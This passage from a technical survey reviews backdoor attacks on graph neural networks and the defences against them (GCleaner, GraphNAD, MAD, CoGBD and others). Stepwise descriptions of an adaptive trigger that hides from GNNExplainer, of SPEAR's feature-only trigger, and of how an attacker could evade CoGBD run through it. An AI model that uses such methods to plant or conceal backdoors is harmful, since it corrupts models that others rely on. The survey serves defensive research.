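| TRAP | 56% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| LIN | 48% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Adaptive | 45% | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The detector separates poisoned from clean graphs clearly for random and LIN triggers, and less clearly for adaptive and TRAP triggers. For motif triggers, its F1 is no better than the score from flagging every graph, and for clean-label attacks it is much worse.

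The clean-label results also fit this reading. Downer and colleagues found that requiring only one positive metric worked best against clean-label attacks at every threshold they tried. F1 was highest, at 0.933, when they loosened the thresholds to the median of the clean values. They suggest that clean-label triggers are subtle and disturb few metrics. A simpler explanation is that flagging nearly every graph works best when 87% of them are poisoned, and doing so would give an F1 of almost exactly 0.933.

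The high share of poisoned graphs also affects the comparison with XGBD. Guan and colleagues set a very strict loss threshold for XGBD, which suits a dataset where poisoned graphs are rare. When half the graphs are poisoned, a strict detector loses a lot of F1 by missing poisoned graphs and gains little by avoiding false alarms. The F1 gap is widest for motif triggers, where the combined detector scores 0.707 and XGBD scores 0.193, but flagging every graph would score about 0.73. The result shows that XGBD misses most motif triggers, but not that the combined detector can tell them from clean graphs.

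For random triggers, a recall of about 80% and a false rejection rate of about 20% would reproduce both the F1 and the accuracy with two positives. These rates can be applied to more realistic mixtures of 1,000 graphs:

| Poisoned graphs | Poisoned graphs flagged | Clean graphs flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 376 | 106 | 78% | 0.79 |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 0.44 |
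| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 0.29 |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, nearly five of every six flagged graphs would be clean. If stricter thresholds made each metric positive for 5% of clean graphs instead of 25%, and the metrics were independent, only about 4% of clean graphs would have two positives. But with thresholds at the 5th and 95th percentiles, the best average F1 against TRAP fell from 0.79 to 0.28. Since stricter thresholds make false alarms rarer, the drop must come mainly from missed poisoned graphs.

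### Fewer poisoned graphs and fewer trusted ones

Downer and colleagues repeated the tests at a 10% poisoning rate to check whether their original 20% rate had inflated the results. With two positives, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.76 for random triggers and from 0.75 to 0.74 for the adaptive attack. Across all six attacks, F1 at the 10% rate was between 0.73 and 0.77. They conclude that the method remains viable at realistic rates.

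The small drop suggests that the evaluated mixture did not follow the poisoning rate. If it had, halving the number of poisoned graphs should have cut F1 from about 0.62 to 0.44, by the calculation above. The test does support the narrower but still useful claim that explanations were nearly as distinctive when the model learned the trigger from half as many examples.

The attacks in this test were also fairly weak, with success rates at 10% poisoning ranging from 57% for clean-label triggers to 80% for LIN. Downer and colleagues found that stronger attacks tend to be easier to detect, so this detector might catch an attacker who uses a stronger trigger more often than the averages suggest. But an attacker could also choose a weaker trigger to avoid detection and accept a lower success rate.

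Another test reduced the trusted set from 50 graphs to 20. Against random triggers, F1 with two positives was 0.76, compared with 0.79 for the full set. The quartiles are only estimates, though. With *n* trusted graphs, the share of new clean graphs beyond a quartile threshold has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n + 2}}$$

That is 6 percentage points for 50 graphs and 9 for 20. A defender with 20 trusted graphs could easily end up with a metric that flags a third of clean graphs instead of a quarter. Clean training graphs may cross the confidence threshold even more often if the trusted graphs were not part of the training set, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on.

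Twenty trusted graphs is a small requirement for DBLP, which has 5,000 graphs. MUTAG has only 188, so the default of 50 is more than a quarter of the dataset.

### An attack that hides from the explanation tool

Six of the seven metrics need a model, and five of those need an explanation, so an attacker might escape by making the trigger look unimportant to GNNExplainer. Downer and colleagues built an attack to do this. It uses a surrogate classifier, which the attacker trains in place of the defender's model, and a second network that generates triggers one edge at a time:

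1. Train the surrogate on clean graphs.
2. For each graph the attacker plans to poison, have the generator score every missing edge, and add the one with the highest score.
3. Imitate GNNExplainer on the altered graph, adjusting its edge mask to explain why the surrogate would predict the target label.
4. Update the generator to lower the mask values of the edges it added.
5. After several rounds, use the generator to add a full trigger to each chosen graph, and retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data.
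6. Repeat from the second step until the generator stops improving.

If *M* is the mask and *B* marks the edges that were missing from the clean graph, the generator minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} B_{ij}$$

With a retrained surrogate, the generator learns to make triggers that are hard to detect from explanations of a backdoored model, which is the kind of model the defender will have. These triggers blend into the graph better than a random subgraph does.

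Under the adaptive attack, the detector's average F1 was 0.73, only slightly below the 0.79 for random triggers. The elbow and curvature metrics seem to be the main reason the drop was small. Among graphs with exactly two positive metrics, each accounted for 22% of the positives, compared with 14% if the positives were split evenly among the seven metrics. Both metrics measure the shape of the explanation tool's loss curve, which still shows how the tool reached the final mask values even though the generator suppresses those values.

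The attacker's aims also conflict, because an edge that GNNExplainer scores as unimportant is often one that the model hardly uses, and a backdoor works only if the model uses its trigger. The generator's objective does not reward triggers that are easy to learn. Its triggers had an attack success rate of 61% at 20% poisoning, slightly below the 66% for random triggers.

The adaptive attack is a weaker test than its name suggests because its generator does not account for prediction confidence, node degree variance or the loss curve. An attacker who knew the whole detector could add a penalty for each. Downer and colleagues regard the adaptive attack as the strongest threat to their method, but the detector's F1 with two positives was lower on motif triggers, which were not designed to evade it.

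A defender could try to make the explanations harder to manipulate. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) proposes XGNNCert, which hashes edges into groups, as the certified vote for federated training does. It then explains a graph built around each group and keeps the edges with the most votes across these explanations. Each changed edge can alter at most one of them, which guarantees a minimum overlap between the final explanations before and after the change. The proof assumes a fixed classifier, so it does not cover attacks that poison the training data.

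### After the detector flags a graph

*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (2025) groups this detector with XGBD as methods that identify a backdoor but cannot eliminate the trigger. The defender therefore has to discard the flagged graphs or inspect them by hand, then retrain.

If 50 of 1,000 training graphs were poisoned, discarding the flagged graphs would remove 230 at the rates estimated above, 190 of them clean. Ten poisoned graphs would remain among the other 770, or 1.3% of the new training set, which is enough for some attacks.

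## 2024 to 2025: removing a backdoor from a trained model

Discarding suspect graphs helps only a defender who can retrain the model. A company that has downloaded a model to screen molecules has the model's weights and perhaps a few dozen molecules it has tested itself, but not the original training data. Its simplest option is to fine-tune the model on those molecules.

### Why fine-tuning can leave the backdoor in place

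Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the weight affects the model's errors on the clean data. Suppose a weight *w* multiplies a signal *b*, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the target label, and let *y* be 1 if the graph really belongs to the target class and 0 if not. Fine-tuning adjusts *w* in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - y)\, b$$

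Every clean graph has *b* = 0, so training on clean graphs never changes *w*. A real network has no weight used only for the trigger, so this training does disturb the backdoor, but only as a side effect.

Experiments on image models fit this account. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that fine-tuning steadily reduced errors on clean images but left the weights in the region where the trigger works. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that the poisoning rate also matters. In models poisoned at 10%, triggered and clean images had separate representations, so retraining the last layer could break the trigger's link to the target label. At 1%, the representations overlapped and retraining the last layer no longer worked.

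Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on graphs in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*. They fine-tuned models of three GNN designs that had been trained on the PROTEINS dataset and backdoored with the GTA attack. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 94% and clean accuracy averaged 74%. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Clean graphs, as a share of the dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN |
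|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% (72%) | 86% (69%) | 42% (60%) |
| 10% | 80% (72%) | 63% (73%) | 36% (64%) |
| 20% | 63% (74%) | 39% (72%) | 23% (70%) |

Their abstract reports that 20% clean data brings the ASR below 25%, but this holds only for GIN. The GIN result with 5% clean data is also less impressive than it looks, because an accuracy of 60% is no better than always choosing the more common class. Such losses probably occur because the model overfits to a small clean set that does not cover everything in the training data, as *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) explains.

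Lin and colleagues also found that the effect of fine-tuning varied between datasets. After fine-tuning, GTA's ASR, averaged over three GNN designs, was 90% on AIDS and 91% on PROTEINS, but 32% on ENZYMES. In node classification, UGBA's ASR was 77% on Cora and 38% on Flickr, where accuracy fell from 44% to 29%.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (2024) studies backdoors in graph prompts, which are small trainable additions that adapt a pretrained model to a new task. Simple fine-tuning severely weakened an ordinary backdoor, so the paper's attack also trains the backdoor to withstand small changes to the prompt. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack that kept a high ASR after fine-tuning, while earlier attacks weakened. In *Backdoor Attacks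 on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns models that generate graphs, 100 extra rounds of training on clean graphs hardly changed the ASR.

### GCleaner: recovering a trigger and unlearning it

Clean graphs do not activate the backdoor, so a defender could try to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it. In *No Matter What You Do*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built GCleaner to do this for graph classification. They call it the first backdoor mitigation method for GNNs, although BloGBaD had already included a fine-tuning step.

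GCleaner relies on the fact that a backdoored model gives very similar outputs for different graphs once they contain the trigger. For a model with a random subgraph backdoor, the average similarity between outputs rose from 0.50 without the trigger to 0.87 with it. In a clean model, the same trigger raised it only from 0.37 to 0.42. GCleaner searches for a pattern that has this effect:

1. Use GNNExplainer to find the least important nodes in each clean graph.
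2. Have a small generator network read those nodes' features and produce a group of trigger nodes, with features and edges, to replace them.
3. Adjust the generator until different graphs containing its triggers produce similar outputs.

Replacing unimportant nodes leaves the evidence for the true label in place, so the generated pattern has to be strong enough to override it. If $G'_p$ and $G'_q$ are two clean graphs with generated triggers, *f* gives the model's output and *T* is the required similarity, the generator minimises

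$$\sum_{p,q} \max\left(0,\; T - \cos\left(f(G'_p), f(G'_q)\right)\right)$$

The paper's formula has an extra minus sign, presumably a misprint, that would reward dissimilar outputs. The formula does not include the target label, so the defender doesn't need to know it.

For the unlearning stage, GCleaner makes two copies of the model. It fine-tunes one on the clean graphs and freezes it as a teacher. The other, the student, starts with the backdoor intact and learns to minimise

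$$\|f(G') - f(G)\|^2 + \|f(G) - f_{\text{teacher}}(G)\|^2 + \lambda H$$

The first term makes the student treat a graph the same way with and without the recovered trigger, and the second keeps its outputs on clean graphs close to the teacher's. *H* measures how far the trigger shifts the student's attention between nodes, layer by layer.

For example, a student might score a clean molecule 3 for "toxic" and 1 for "harmless", but 0 and 6 once the trigger is added. The first term is then 3² + 5² = 34. Training could reduce it by changing either pair of scores, even if that made the student classify the clean molecule as harmless too. If the teacher's scores for the clean molecule are 3.5 and 1, the second term is only 0.25, but it would grow if the student's clean scores changed in that way.

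In a test on the AIDS dataset with random subgraph triggers, the first term alone cut the ASR from 96% to 10%, but accuracy fell from 97% to 79%. Adding the second term raised accuracy to 92% and the ASR to 13%. The full method had an ASR of 7% and an accuracy of 95%.

The main tests use the Bitcoin, COLLAB, AIDS and Fingerprint datasets, and cover GTA as well as attacks with random subgraph, explanation-based and motif triggers. The defender had 3% of each dataset as clean graphs, which is between 35 and 150 graphs. The defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from between 77% and 100% to between 0% and 7%, and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. With only 1% clean data, it still brought the ASR below 10%.

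On Bitcoin, GCleaner had an ASR between 0% and 3.4% and an accuracy of 68%. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because about 72% of the graphs are in the non-target class. A model that always predicted that class would have an ASR of zero and a higher accuracy than GCleaner.

### When the recovered trigger is wrong

A pattern that fools the model is not necessarily the attacker's trigger. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared placing the generated trigger on random nodes with placing it on the least important ones. These are their results on AIDS:

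| Attack and placement | Similarity to the real trigger's effect | Success of the recovered trigger | ASR of the real trigger after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, random nodes | 0.81 | 100% | 18% |
| GTA, least important nodes | 0.62 | 100% | 2% |
| Motif, random nodes | 0.56 | 82% | 31% |
| Motif, least important nodes | 0.64 | 80% | 4% |

The recovered triggers fooled the model about equally often in both positions, but unlearning the randomly placed ones left much more of the backdoor in place. The paper suggests that random placement finds a natural weakness of the model instead of the backdoor. For GTA, the trigger that was less useful for unlearning also affected the model more like the real trigger did. A defender therefore has no reliable sign that recovery has worked, since measuring the ASR requires the real trigger.

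The size of the recovered trigger also affects the results. The ASR on AIDS was still 23% with a single node, and accuracy fell to 81% with the largest size tested. The main result matches a setting of about three nodes, which is also the size of the attacker's trigger, and a defender would have to guess that size.

NeuralCleanse, which looks for one small change that works on every input, failed against triggers that differ from graph to graph. GCleaner handles these triggers better because its generator can produce a different pattern for each graph. But it assumes that all triggered graphs end up with similar outputs. An attacker who used two triggers with two target labels would create two groups of similar outputs, and a search that found one group could leave the other backdoor in place. GCleaner's generator replaces a compact group of nodes, so it may not reproduce the scattered edge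 changes made by TRAP, an attack it was not tested against.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested an attacker who trains triggered graphs to have dissimilar outputs. The attacker could not keep both the attack success rate and accuracy high, because graphs that share a target label need fairly similar outputs. The researchers acknowledge that against this attack GCleaner recovers only an ordinary weakness, and that unlearning that weakness cannot completely remove the backdoor.

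A low ASR after unlearning may also be temporary. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that purified image models with a low ASR regained their backdoors when an attacker retuned them for a few rounds, but models fine-tuned on real triggered images with correct labels did not. This favours defences that find actual poisoned samples, such as RIGBD and the later method of Yang, Tang and colleagues, which trains the model against the victim and trigger nodes it identifies.

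### GraphNAD: correcting the layers without finding the trigger

GraphNAD, the defence in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, fine-tunes one copy of the model as a teacher and keeps the backdoored original as a student, as GCleaner does. It compares the two models' intermediate layers, whereas GCleaner compares their outputs, and it does not look for a trigger. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that the parts of the network responsible for the backdoor are only weakly active on clean graphs, so the comparison has to magnify small differences.

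At each layer, GraphNAD gives every node *v* an attention value

$$a_v = \frac{d_v}{\max_u d_u} \sum_i |h_{v,i}|^p$$

where $d_v$ is the node's number of neighbours and $h_{v,i}$ are the numbers in its representation. Suppose one node has two neighbours and the representation (1, 2), and another has four neighbours, the most in the graph, and the representation (3, 4). With *p* = 1, their values are 1.5 and 7. With *p* = 2, the default, they are 2.5 and 25, so the gap is much wider. GraphNAD rescales the values and trains the student to match the teacher's at every layer.

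It also compares how representations change between layers in the student and the teacher. For each pair of layers, it takes the difference between their representations, scales it to a standard length and measures how far the student's distribution of these differences is from the teacher's. Ordinary training on the clean labels continues alongside both comparisons.

The evidence that this removes a backdoor is experimental. Why it works is not obvious, since the teacher is itself a fine-tuned backdoored model and a perfect copy of it would keep whatever backdoor remained. In one test on the AIDS dataset, training without either comparison left an ASR of 39%. Matching attention values reduced it to 3.6%, matching the changes between layers to 10%, and using both to 0.6%. Accuracy was about 90% with either comparison alone and 97.5% with both.

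Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested random subgraph triggers, motif triggers and GTA on four datasets, with 3% clean data and GIN as the default model. GraphNAD's ASR was between 0.5% and 3.5% in all 12 combinations of attack and dataset. It stayed below 7% when they replaced GIN with GCN, GAT or GraphSAGE. The table shows the ASR under GTA, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Prune | Randomised smoothing | GraphNAD |
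|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 96% (73%) | 5% (61%) | 97% (41%) | 93% (58%) | 1.5% (73%) |
| COLLAB | 92% (80%) | 3% (62%) | 10% (64%) | 99.5% (71%) | 0.5% (78%) |
| AIDS | 100% (99%) | 10% (83%) | 96% (61%) | 55% (91%) | 0.6% (99%) |
| Fingerprint | 99% (60%) | 44% (42%) | 99% (30%) | 59% (58%) | 3.5% (59%) |

GraphNAD clearly does best, but the figures for the other methods vary between papers. The GraphNAD and GCleaner papers share a first author, Jiale Zhang, and both tested GTA on GIN models at the same poisoning rate. Anti-Backdoor Learning left an ASR of 55% on AIDS in the GCleaner paper but 10% in the GraphNAD paper, and randomised smoothing left 45% on COLLAB in the GCleaner paper but 99.5% in the GraphNAD paper. Prune is also at a disadvantage because it was designed for node classification.

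GraphNAD kept the attack success rate below 8% against an adaptive version of GTA, which was trained to make a backdoored model's attention resemble a clean model's. But accuracy fell from 76% to 66% on PROTEINS and from 78% to 66% on COLLAB. The paper describes this loss as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. An attacker who cannot preserve the backdoor might still cause its removal to reduce the model's accuracy substantially.

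### Anti-Backdoor Learning on graphs

Anti-Backdoor Learning, introduced for images in a 2021 paper of the same name, needs no clean data, but the defender must have the suspect training set and control training. Early in training, the method holds each example's loss near a set value and isolates the examples whose loss still falls lowest. Later, it trains the model to do badly on the isolated examples while learning the rest normally. Isolating 1% of the images was enough to unlearn a backdoor even when half the training set was poisoned.

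Lin and colleagues found that the loss fell at similar speeds for clean and triggered graphs, which made it unreliable for isolating poisoned graphs. With the GTA attack and a 10% poisoning rate, 93% of the graphs isolated from ENZYMES were poisoned, but only 34% of those from AIDS were. Guan and colleagues had found low shares of poisoned graphs in both datasets, so the results vary between experiments as well as datasets.

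Unlearning also did damage when isolation worked. Most of a poisoned graph is ordinary, so training the model to fail on the whole graph makes it rely less on genuine structure too. On PROTEINS, removing the trigger's influence this way lowered accuracy by over 15 points. On ENZYMES, which has six classes, Anti-Backdoor Learning left accuracy at 16.7%, the same as random guessing.

The proposed alternative, MADE, isolates graphs whose linked nodes are unusually dissimilar or similar, then fills any remaining places in the isolated set with low-loss graphs. This raised the poisoned share of the isolated AIDS graphs from 34% to 82%. MADE then learns a mask that weakens suspect edges, so that the model can keep using the clean part of each graph. With MADE, the average attack success rate was 2.7% on AIDS and zero on the other three graph-classification datasets. Accuracy on AIDS fell by 2.5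 points.

Lin and colleagues also borrowed Adversarial Neuron Pruning from image research. It hardly worked in graph classification, leaving an average ASR of at least 98% on all four datasets.

### Self-distillation: using early layers to restrain later ones

GSD-BD uses the backdoored model as its own teacher. *Defending Graph Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks via Symmetry-Aware Graph Self-Distillation* (2025) adapts it from GNN-SD, an earlier method for keeping node representations distinct in deep GNNs. The central quantity is the margin between a graph's highest class score and the next highest:

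$$M = \max\left(0,\; \phi_c - \max_{k \neq c} \phi_k\right)$$

where $\phi_c$ is the score of the predicted class. The defender calculates margins for a trusted set, 5% of the dataset in the tests, and fits a distribution to them. GSD-BD flags other graphs whose margins would be very unlikely under that distribution. It then fine-tunes the model so that the margins of flagged graphs do not grow sharply from one layer to the next, while training normally on unflagged graphs.

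The paper argues that a trigger must produce a large margin. If the model favours a clean graph's true class by at least τ, and a triggered graph's target class by at least τ, the trigger must shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. This assumes that the trigger's effect adds to the graph's own scores. Even then, the argument does not prove that triggered graphs have larger margins. With τ = 2, a clean graph could score 5 for its true class and 3 for the target. A trigger that adds 4 to the target's score would raise it to 7, so the margin would be 2 both with and without the trigger.

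In practice, the margins separated the graphs. GSD-BD's detector was at least 90% accurate against three attacks on the PROTEINS, Bitcoin, AIDS and NCI1 datasets, although its precision fell to 86% in one PROTEINS test. An attacker who trained the model to be only moderately confident about triggered graphs might evade the detector more often.

For GTA on NCI1 with a GIN model, GSD-BD removed 96% of the original attack success rate. The explainability defence and DMGNN each removed 71%, and Prune removed 36%. On the other datasets GSD-BD removed over 83%, so an attack that had succeeded every time could still succeed on up to 17% of triggered graphs. For GTA on NCI1 with a GCN, GSD-BD lowered accuracy by about two points, compared with five for the other defences.

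Besides the trusted set, GSD-BD needs a pool of data that includes triggered graphs, because its correction acts on flagged graphs. The experiments put triggers in half of the test graphs. A company with only a few clean molecules could calculate their margins but would have no triggered graphs to correct the model with.

### MAD: sanitising the graph instead of the weights

*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* introduces multidimensional anomaly detection (MAD). MAD removes suspect parts of a node-classification graph so that a model trained on the rest is clean. It does not repair a trained model, despite the paper's title. The defender needs the training graph and must train two helper models, but does not need a set of clean data.

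MAD deletes nodes or edges that look unusual on any of three measures:

- **Feature spread:** nodes whose own feature values have a high standard deviation, because trigger generators tend to produce unnatural values.
- **Representation distance:** edges that join nodes far apart in a trained GNN's representations.
- **Prediction entropy:** nodes that the model classifies with unusual certainty.

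Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p* over the class probabilities. A node with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, while one with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, so MAD would flag the first node as suspicious. This measure does not depend on a false label, so it can also detect clean-label attacks.

In tests on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, MAD reduced the ASR to at most 3.8% for GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a clean-label version of UGBA. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the undefended model's. Outlier detection did as well as MAD or better against several of these attacks, but it again failed against DPGBA, while MAD reduced that attack's ASR to 0.7% or less.

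The comparison with RIGBD and DMGNN is less informative because their figures were probably not measured in the same experiment. They match those of Sui and colleagues to the last decimal, although Sui and colleagues used a different GNN design and poisoned more nodes.

MAD deletes a fixed share of the graph, 3% for each measure on Cora and PubMed and 1% on the larger networks. Most of the deleted nodes are genuine, as with outlier detection on PubMed, but deleting them hardly affected average accuracy. The ASR changed sharply with the thresholds, and *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* recommends tuning them for each dataset, which a real defender would have to do without seeing the ASR.

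### Clean data, triggers and tasks compared

| Method | Clean data in the main tests | Other data or access | What it has to find | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5% to 20% on PROTEINS | Weights | Nothing | Graph and node classification |
| GCleaner | 3% | Weights | A working substitute for the trigger | Graph classification |
| GraphNAD | 3% | Weights | Nothing | Graph classification |
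| GSD-BD | 5% | Weights and a pool containing triggered graphs | Triggered graphs | Graph classification |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | None | Training set and control of training | Poisoned samples | Graph and node classification |
| MAD | None | Training graph and control of training | Trigger nodes or edges | Node classification |

GCleaner and GraphNAD are the only specialised methods here that suit the company with a downloaded model and a few dozen molecules. GraphNAD avoids the risk of recovering the wrong trigger, but its designers say it may work less well on networks with fewer than three layers. They also claim that it protects node classification, but they tested it only on graph classification and later describe extending it to node classification as an open problem.

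### When the clean data is poisoned

Every method that uses clean data assumes that nobody has tampered with it. If a graph in GCleaner's clean set already contains the real trigger, the model gives it the target label. The first unlearning term then pulls the output for the recovered trigger towards that label instead of away from it. In GraphNAD, the same graph would help the teacher keep the backdoor, especially if the graph were also recorded with the target label. In GSD-BD, it could widen the range of margins that the detector treats as normal.

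Checking the labels of supposedly clean examples may not be enough. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) studied a student model that learns from a teacher with no backdoor. The attacker added images that contained a trigger and were altered so that the teacher already gave them the target label. The student learned the backdoor from the teacher's outputs. The experiments used images, but GCleaner and GraphNAD also train a student to match a teacher's outputs or intermediate layers on a small set of supposedly clean examples.

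A defender who distrusts data from the model's supplier could use a public dataset from another source. Both graph methods can work this way, with some loss of performance. GCleaner cleaned AIDS models using graphs from NCI1 or COLLAB, leaving an ASR of 9% to 13% and an accuracy of 88% to 93%. GraphNAD used NCI1 or the related NCI109 dataset. Its ASR was 1% or less in four of six tests but reached 18% in one, and its accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%, compared with at least 97% when it used clean AIDS graphs.

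## 2025 to 2026: triggers that look like clean data, and the defences that answer them

Most defences up to 2024 relied on a suspicious edge, an unusual structure or a wrong label to find poisoned samples. Two attacks from 2025 avoid leaving these signs. SPEAR changes node features and leaves every edge in place. DPSBA, an attack on graph classification, fits its triggers to clean graphs and keeps the graphs' correct labels. The newer defences look for effects that are harder to hide.

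### SPEAR: a trigger without an edge

In *SPEAR*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the edge joining a trigger to its victim is the weak point of older attacks. They tested four of these attacks on OGB-arxiv, and each failed against at least one defence. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR). GNNGuard is a GNN that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

| Defence | Random subgraph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
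|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 75% | 97% | 95% |
| Outlier detection | 13% | 0% | 10% | 92% |
| RIGBD | 0% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GNNGuard | 40% | 1% | 97% | 91% |

SPEAR works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on clean data and choose victims from every class, preferring nodes the classifier is unsure about. These nodes have less evidence for their true label to compete with the trigger.
2. Rank the features by how much they help the classifier, and select the top few. The attacker skips any feature that would be hard to change, such as a credit record.
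3. Train a generator that reads a victim's neighbourhood and sets new values for the selected features, with a penalty for large changes.
4. Give the victims the target label.

The ranking uses a version of the Shapley value. If *r*(*S*) measures how well the classifier predicts from a set of features *S*, and *D* is the full set, the importance of feature *m* is

$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{m\}} \binom{|D|-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left(r(S \cup \{m\}) - r(S)\right)$$

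Suppose one feature scores 0.4 alone, a second scores 0.1 alone, and the two together score 0.6. The first adds 0.4 by itself and 0.5 when combined with the second, so its importance is the average, 0.45. The second feature's importance, calculated the same way, is 0.15, so SPEAR would put the trigger in the first.

The trigger uses the same features in every victim node, which helps the model learn the pattern, but the values differ from node to node. The attacker needs few features. In later tests, it could use about 29 of Cora's 1,443 features and five of OGB-arxiv's 128.

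SPEAR leaves the graph's structure unchanged, which breaks any defence that depends on trigger edges, including RIGBD. Defences that use only structure have even less evidence to detect. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Defense* describes one, TCF, which screens nodes for rare or unusually dense surroundings and then applies a detector trained on synthetic trigger subgraphs. TCF would compute the same values before and after a SPEAR attack.

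### CoGBD: comparing a node with its neighbourhood

CoGBD, the defence that Pan, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, relies on feature-based homophily. This is the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

$$H(v) = \mathrm{sim}\left(x_v,\; \mathrm{AGG}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

AGG can be an average and sim can be cosine similarity. Prune also measures similarity, but only between the two nodes that an edge connects. Feature-based homophily can fall even when the attacker adds no edges.

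Suppose a node has features (3, 1) and two neighbours whose average is (4, 2). Its homophily is 0.99. A feature trigger that raises the node's second feature to 9 lowers this to 0.71. An attacker could instead leave the node's features unchanged and attach a trigger node with features (1, 14). The neighbours' average becomes (3, 6), and the homophily also falls to 0.71.

The gap in homophily between clean nodes and victims varies across real networks. On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes averaged 0.81 under SPEAR and victims averaged 0.09. On Flickr, the averages were 0.32 and 0.31, so homophily alone would hardly distinguish them. UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv averaged 0.80, compared with 0.83 for clean nodes.

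Pan and colleagues also present a theorem that any effective attack lowers the expected homophily of poisoned nodes, but this conclusion follows largely from the theorem's assumptions. For subgraph triggers, the proof assumes that changing a victim's neighbourhood lowers its similarity to that neighbourhood by some margin, which is close to assuming the conclusion. For feature triggers, it assumes that the attacker has no reason to make other changes that restore the similarity, but an attacker who knows about CoGBD does have one.

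The detector therefore uses homophily as one part of a broader test:

1. Train a network to compress each node and its surroundings into a short code, and to rebuild both the node's features and its neighbours' combined features from that code.
2. Calculate an error for every node.
3. Flag the 3% of nodes with the largest errors.
4. Cut the edges of flagged nodes that have no training label, since these may be trigger nodes.
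5. Train the final classifier normally on most labelled nodes, but train it away from the recorded labels of the flagged ones.

If *x* is a node's features, *m* is its neighbours' combined features, and a hat marks a rebuilt value, the error is

$$e = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \|m - \hat{m}\|^2 + \beta \|x - \hat{m}\|^2$$

The first two terms are large when the node or its neighbourhood is unusual in itself, and the third is large when the node does not match its neighbourhood.

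The table gives the ASR of SPEAR under each defence.

| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Prune | 100% | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Outlier detection | 99% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| RIGBD | 62% | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| GNNGuard | 53% | 70% | 45% | 98% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 97% | 93% | 20% | 95% |
| CoGBD | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

CoGBD kept the attack success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA below 3% on all four datasets, and its clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the undefended model's.

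### What CoGBD's tests leave open

On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's ASR stayed at zero when Pan and colleagues removed the homophily term. Removing either of the other terms made almost no difference, so a SPEAR victim seems to be unusual in several ways at once. Combining the terms mattered more for subgraph triggers. Without the homophily term, the ASR rose to 79% for DPGBA and 54% for UGBA.

Most of the nodes that CoGBD flags under SPEAR are clean. The training part of OGB-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so a 3% cut flags about 4,100. At most 565 of these can be victims, so at least 86% of the flags are false alarms. Pan and colleagues report recall but not precision.

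To limit the damage, CoGBD weights each labelled node by its error, so a node barely over the threshold affects the reversed training less than one far above it. The printed weight formula has a minus sign, presumably a misprint, that would do the opposite. Without the weights, accuracy under SPEAR fell from 67.2% to 63.9%.

Pan and colleagues call CoGBD the first universal defence for graphs, one that handles both subgraph and feature triggers. DShield had already cut the success rate of both kinds of attack, including a clean-label attack that alters features. Their comparison omits DShield, so there is no direct evidence of which defence works better.

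All four attacks in the tests also predate CoGBD, so none was designed to evade it. In the example above, the attacker could raise the victim's first feature to 18 as well as its second to 9. The features (18, 9) point in the same direction as the neighbours' average of (4, 2), so the cosine similarity would be 1, higher than before the attack. The other parts of the error might still expose the large values, but a generator trained against the whole error could look for smaller changes that avoid this. UGBA and DPGBA got past earlier defences in this way.

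### PRAETORIAN: correlation inside the trigger and influence outside it

Every attacker needs enough influence to change the victim's prediction, and Yang, Tang and colleagues designed PRAETORIAN around that need. The influence can come from a few powerful trigger nodes or from many weaker ones acting together, and PRAETORIAN has a test for each.

The internal test hides one node's features and asks a trained network to rebuild them from the surrounding graph. Nodes in a trigger tend to form a regular pattern that a model can memorise, so the others should make a missing one easy to predict. If *x* is a node's real features and *x′* the rebuilt ones, its score is

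$$S_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{(1 - \cos(x, x'))^{3}}$$

A similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 1,000, while 0.5 gives 8. This scoring is nearly the reverse of outlier detection, which flags nodes that are hard to rebuild. DPGBA trained its triggers to be easy to rebuild, which makes them easier for the internal test to find.

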